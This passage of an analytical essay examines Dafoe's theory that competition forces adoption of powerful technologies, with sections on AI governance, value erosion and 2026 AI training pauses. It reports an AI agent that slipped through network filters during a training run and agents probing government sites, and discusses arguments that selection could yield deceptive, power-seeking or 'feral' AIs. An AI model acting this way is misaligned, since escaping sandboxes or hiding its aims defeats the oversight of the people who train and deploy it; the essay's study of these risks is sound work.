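Few published responses name Dafoe's theory, so most of the objections to it come from disputes over similar work. A common objection is that selection theories produce "just so" stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. Anyone can look at a technology that spread and think of an advantage that would explain why. If "fit" just means "whatever survived", the explanation is circular.

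Thomas (2013), a doctoral student in computational social science, made a similar complaint about the 2013 simulation in a letter to the journal that published it. He thought the "ultrasocial traits" could stand for any resource or skill that makes a region powerful. Turchin replied on his blog that these traits benefit the whole society but burden the smaller groups within it, so their spread needs explaining in a way that the spread of an ordinary asset does not. This distinction is fair in theory, but in the simulation a trait is only a 1 or a 0 that adds to a society's power and is easily lost. Any other source of power that is hard to maintain would behave the same way.

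Dafoe's main safeguard is his choice of case. Japan had moved in the opposite direction for two centuries, so the theory could have failed there if Perry's ships had made no difference. Another safeguard is to test whether a technology gives an advantage without using its spread as evidence, as experiments with Roman saddles did for the stirrup. This is easy for steam warships, because the Japanese could see what they did before owning any. It is also possible for the British grid, since engineers could compare the cost of electricity from large and small systems before Parliament acted. It is harder for early farming and the first states, because we mostly know about the societies that prevailed.

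Ideology and status are harder to rule out. Dafoe acknowledges that communities imitate those they admire, who are often rich and powerful. Meiji Japan copied Western ballroom dancing as well as Western artillery. Even the dancing may have had a strategic purpose, since the government wanted Western powers to treat Japan as an equal and revise unfavourable treaties. But if any copying by a government can count as preparation for competition, no example of copying could be evidence against vicarious selection.

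Evidence about what countries copy, and when, can help show whether prestige is their main motive. If it were, they should copy useless things as eagerly as useful ones, and a change in the balance of power should make little difference. Milner and Solstad's result for televisions and cash machines is evidence against the prestige explanation, but it involves only two technologies, which they chose by judgement. The behaviour of Satsuma and Chōshū is stronger evidence because defeat changed what their leaders did.

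### Decisive weapons and nuclear restraint

Military historians have a different worry, that weapons seldom decide wars by themselves. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, notes that they have mostly sidestepped the debate about determinism. Their attention to tactics, leadership and soldiers' experience partly protects them from determinism, but he thinks they can still slip into it without noticing, especially when they write about "military revolutions". For example, popular histories of the Japanese civil wars credit Oda Nobunaga's victory at Nagashino in 1575 to gunners firing in rotating volleys, but historians now doubt that the volleys happened, and his army was also much larger and fought from behind palisades.

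Dafoe's later work partly agrees with the historians. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) found that the military effects of electricity were broad and slow. Electricity gave armies and navies radio, searchlights, better submarines and more productive factories, but this took decades and depended on civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, yet it lacked the engineers and factories to make full use of electricity. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

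This is consistent with the 2015 theory, in which technology includes the factories and the training, but it makes the theory less precise. If an advantage takes decades to appear and depends on a whole economy, neither a government at the time nor a historian afterwards can easily tell which technology caused it.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which looks like a counterexample to the theory. Restraint between nuclear powers is easy to explain, because an attacker would expect retaliation and so gains nothing by striking first. Restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons is harder to explain. The United States, for example, accepted defeat in Vietnam without using them. American leaders had reason to fear Soviet or Chinese intervention, but the political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued that moral revulsion, which she calls the nuclear taboo,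 also held them back.

Dafoe could reply that the pressure to win was weak because defeat in Vietnam did not threaten the survival of the United States. This reply is plausible, but the argument would become circular if he treated every case of restraint as proof that the pressure was weak.

Many countries that could build nuclear weapons have also chosen not to, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Some of this restraint depended on stronger states. The United States protected several of these countries, and Milner and Solstad cite research showing that it cooperated with the Soviet Union during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology. They suggest that such cooperation is easier when a few states hold most of the power. If so, restraint might weaken as power spreads to more countries. The Tokugawa kept their peace for more than two centuries before Perry came,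 so 81 years without the use of nuclear weapons in war does not show that non-use is permanent.

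## The argument in AI governance, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance, the study of how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced AI. Much of his writing on the subject since then centers on competition between firms and between states, but he does not always say how this relates to his 2015 theory.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses it to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one person or system that could have behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and environment that actors face and would remain even if one actor behaved better. They suggest that after an avalanche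 it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still debate this account, but if it is right, the railways contributed to a disaster while working as intended.

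AI could change incentives in a similar way. If it helped one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if neither side used autonomous weapons.

Incentives also change how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of an Uber self-driving car that hit and killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

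No rival had yet taken Uber's business, so the engineers were responding to competition they expected, as in vicarious selection. Their choice did not help Uber win, and the company agreed to sell the unit in 2020. The crash is good evidence that competition can make people take risks, but it is little evidence about whether competition produces systems that are good at winning.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not cite the 2015 article, but they also find competition hardest to control between countries, where no authority can change the incentives for everyone. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, made almost exactly Dafoe's argument about the open door. He thought the United States would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed.

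### Value erosion

In *AI Governance*, an essay on what the field could achieve, Dafoe (2020) argued that if a race pushes developers to cut corners on safety, it should also push them to give up anything else that gets in the way of winning. He called this value erosion, and suggested that global economic competition was already eroding privacy and relative equality.

Dafoe's 2022 chapter *AI Governance*, in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, warns that ungoverned military and economic competition could in the long run pull humanity towards what is "most adaptive" in that environment "rather than towards what is good". The chapter calls this value erosion and presents it as a generalisation of structural risk. It does not cite the 2015 article, but it uses the same vocabulary and lists a forthcoming paper by MacInnes, Dafoe and Garfinkel on how competitive pressure and technology shape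 the internal structure of states. Value erosion therefore seems to be the 2015 theory applied to the future.

One of the chapter's examples is weaker than it looks. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, which Dafoe thinks captures the logic of value erosion. But a firm that wanted to avoid a break-up would make this claim whether or not it was true, so the notes show only that appeals to competition are useful in politics.

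A common objection is that people in many countries have become richer and freer during two centuries of intense competition. Dafoe replied that this may have depended on the kind of technology. Industrial machines required workers, and later economies required educated ones, so states that treated their citizens fairly well also became more powerful. If AI replaces human labour more than it assists workers, and governments need their citizens' support less, competition could stop rewarding states for treating their citizens well.

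Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a similar argument at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states mostly serve people, partly because both depend on people's work. In the US, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, firms that keep strict human oversight will lose to firms that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

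Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture before voters can tax the profits and share them out. Much of the argument depends on this prediction, which is less certain than the claim that firms will adopt cheaper labour.

### When safety helps a firm to win

One critic of the 2020 essay pointed out that competition often makes products safer. Parents pay more for safe baby products, for instance, so companies advertise their safety. Dafoe answered that he meant safety for the developer, and perhaps the world, and only the part of it that gives no competitive advantage, since competition already provides the rest.

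He also defined competitive pressure more exactly, as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with its own investment when the other side's investment stays the same. The slope is flat if luck alone decides the result, or if a competitor is so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It can be very steep when two rivals are level.

A standard model of contests, which Dafoe does not use in his reply, illustrates how competition can drive up investment without improving either firm's chances. Two firms invest *x* and *y* to win a prize worth *V*, and the first wins with probability *x*^*r*/(*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*), where *r* measures how much investment counts compared with luck. When the firms invest equally, one more unit raises a firm's chance of winning by about *r*/(4*x*). Each firm invests until the expected gain from another unit, *rV*/(4*x*), equals its cost of 1,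 so *x* = *rV*/4. If the prize is worth 100, each firm invests 25 when *r* is 1 and 40 when *r* is 1.6. Each still wins half the time, so if the extra 15 came out of its safety budget, each firm would be less safe and no more likely to win.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a case where competition did not undermine safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards. They credit regulation and liability law for this safety, as well as customers. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

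Dafoe can fit aviation safety into his account, since passengers care about crashes and can avoid an airline they think is unsafe. He also names Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flaws killed 346 people, as a case where commercial pressure seems to have led to excessive risk. But once safety has improved, anyone can say that the improvement must have helped someone compete. To test the claim, we would have to specify in advance which precautions customers can see and will pay for.

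In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe also asks how much risk rational leaders would accept in a race. He compares it to an auction in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. In the textbook version, two bidders each value the prize at some *v* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the best bid is *v*²/2. The average bid is then 1/6, a third of the average value of 1/2. Suppose a leader thinks winning the AI race would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it. Dafoe concludes that this leader should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war in the race.

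The one-third figure is only an illustration. It is an average in this model, and the keenest bidder offers half of what the prize is worth to them. Dafoe expects real races to be worse, because leaders may be overconfident or care about honour, and each side may believe it is the careful one.

### Seatbelts before cars

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe restated the thesis that competition forces groups to adopt powerful technologies. Wiblin then asked what it implied for differential technological development, the attempt to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe's best example was the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car and had ready when cars spread. A vaccine developed before an outbreak would be another. He called differential development very important but saw good reasons to doubt it is feasible.

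Anyone trying to steer technology has to find two viable paths and predict which will turn out better. Identifying even the next viable step is hard, and someone who could do it could build a great business on it. The step must also be one that nobody else is about to take. Predicting the consequences is harder still, because each technology leads to others.

Safety research may have little lasting effect if companies would eventually have done the same work for commercial reasons. People worried about advanced AI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But companies needed something like it to make useful assistants. Dafoe suggested that without the safety researchers, the work might have come about two years later.

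Dafoe still thinks that safety, alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) are very good bets. He advises looking for work that the market would not do in time. For example, today's products give companies little reason to prepare for a future system that hides its aims, and that problem might appear just when it matters most.

The seatbelt also shows a difficulty Dafoe did not mention. When Ford offered seatbelts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only about 2% of its buyers took them. Inventing a protection early does little good if few people will buy it, so differential development may need regulation as well as research.

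Critics of the AI companies object to determinism itself, arguing that citizens lose the chance to imagine alternatives when people talk as though artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. Dafoe replied, as he does to constructivists, that reformers need to know where the system will resist change. This is a fair reply to reformers, but it does not address executives who call a technology inevitable while investing billions in it, and whose predictions help create the competition they say leaves them no choice.

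Dafoe told Wiblin that he joined DeepMind partly because much depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room at pivotal moments. This fits his 2015 theory only if such people can change the terms of competition or choose between equally competitive options. His work on cooperative AI, which aims to help people and AI systems cooperate, is an attempt to change those terms. He argued that a world that had only "90%" solved alignment could still manage if countries coordinated well enough to use AI only where it was safe.

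### Is the competition intense enough?

Since Dafoe himself thinks that military competition has weakened, his theory may not apply to AI at all.

The intensity of the competition is fairly easy to establish. Dafoe's 2022 chapter describes great powers that see leadership in AI as critical to their future wealth and power. It cites American subsidies for chip factories and efforts to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China. He thought the phrase "arms race" was mostly inapt, because most of the rivalry concerned supply chains, industry and prestige. The economic half of the theory therefore has more support than the military half, though the two are hard to separate when the same chips have both economic and military uses.

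A bigger problem is how long the 2015 article's account will hold. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, cites it for the view that choice and imitation shape the modern world more than selection does, but gives two reasons why this may not last. First, if there is a limit to the wealth that people can get from fixed resources, growth in income per person must eventually stop, and population growth could then return people to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too fast for selection to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage of it, but selection could have time to do so if progress slowed.

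Assadi's second reason poses a problem for applying the theory to AI, because if AI speeds up technological change, it should weaken selection among institutions for as long as the acceleration lasts. Firms and governments would still copy whatever seemed to be working, but they would be guessing, much as Uber's engineers were.

Milner and Solstad found that states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated, which suggests that China's rise might speed up the adoption of AI. However, their data end in 2008, and a rivalry between two very large states differs from a world of many states with nearly equal power.

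### Selection among the AIs themselves

Dafoe's theory is mostly about competing groups of people. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will also act on AI systems, because they vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so he expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to end up with AIs that deceive people and seek power.

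Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet these minimal conditions, but so do dogs, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient. The outcome depends on who does the selecting. As long as people decide which systems to copy and which to scrap, they can select against selfishness, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money.

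Hendrycks could answer that a clever AI might behave well only while people were selecting. Boudry and Friederich reply that the AI would already need selfish aims to have a reason to pretend, so deception cannot explain where its selfishness came from. This reply works against the evolutionary argument, but they admit it does not rule out deceptive AIs that arise in some other way.

Their argument weakens Dafoe's position less than Hendrycks's, because a breeder may have rivals too. They note that an army could breed AIs for lethality while fully controlling how they reproduce, just as some people breed fighting dogs. That would be enough for value erosion, because competition could determine what owners asked of their AIs even if the AIs remained perfectly obedient.

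### Ways out

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could let humanity escape competition. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. States could coordinate strongly enough to ban them by agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their rivals, as the sea once allowed Japan to do.

He finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of these. If someone gave each condition a 50% chance of arriving when the earlier ones had not, the chance that none arrives would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. For Assadi, this would be the minimum chance that humanity fails to choose its future, because a world government might also fail to use its power. Such a government might also use its power badly, and both Assadi and Dafoe warn that trying to end competition could create its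 own dangers.

Dafoe's chapter explains why AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, even though coordination sounds the most realistic of the three. AI has far greater civilian value, more countries and firms have it, and inspectors cannot easily tell a dangerous use from a harmless one. An inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival might also reveal secrets the rival could exploit.

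Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in the returns to further effort. A country that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from its 300th warhead. Better AI may keep bringing an advantage, so the slope in Dafoe's definition of competitive pressure could stay steep. Restraint with nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence that countries could show the same restraint with AI.

### Pauses and talks in 2026

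On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

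The pause shows that a leading company can stop briefly while its rivals continue. This is evidence against the view that competition leaves developers no choice at all, but the 2015 theory concerns long-run selection and doesn't predict what a company will do over 11 days. OpenAI also kept ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on running for its customers, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026). A company has selfish reasons to contain an agent that might break into other people's systems, so some of this was probably safety that competition rewards.

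OpenAI had announced an earlier pause in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the caution to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. But 北京商报 reported that, after incidents with its own models, Anthropic suspended non-essential training in some environments and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

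The leading companies also signed a joint letter on "pacing", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown. Under Dafoe's theory, we would expect this from companies that want to slow down but fear doing it alone. We might also expect it from leaders who want their competitors to stay behind them. We cannot tell from the calls alone which motive was stronger.

Governments were less willing to slow down. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and meant to stay ahead.

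By Dafoe's definition, a very large lead should reduce competitive pressure, since slightly less effort would hardly change who wins. If Trump was right about the lead, the United States had more room to slow down than he suggested. His refusal to slow down fits the theory better if he privately thought the race was close. Condon also reports that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, which may be a simpler explanation.

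Trump's agreement with Xi shows that rivals can at least talk about a shared danger. But countries can share information about dangers without slowing down, so the agreement does not show that either would give up an advantage. A pause of many months while a rival kept training would be much stronger evidence against the theory, as would an agreement that both countries kept despite real sacrifices.
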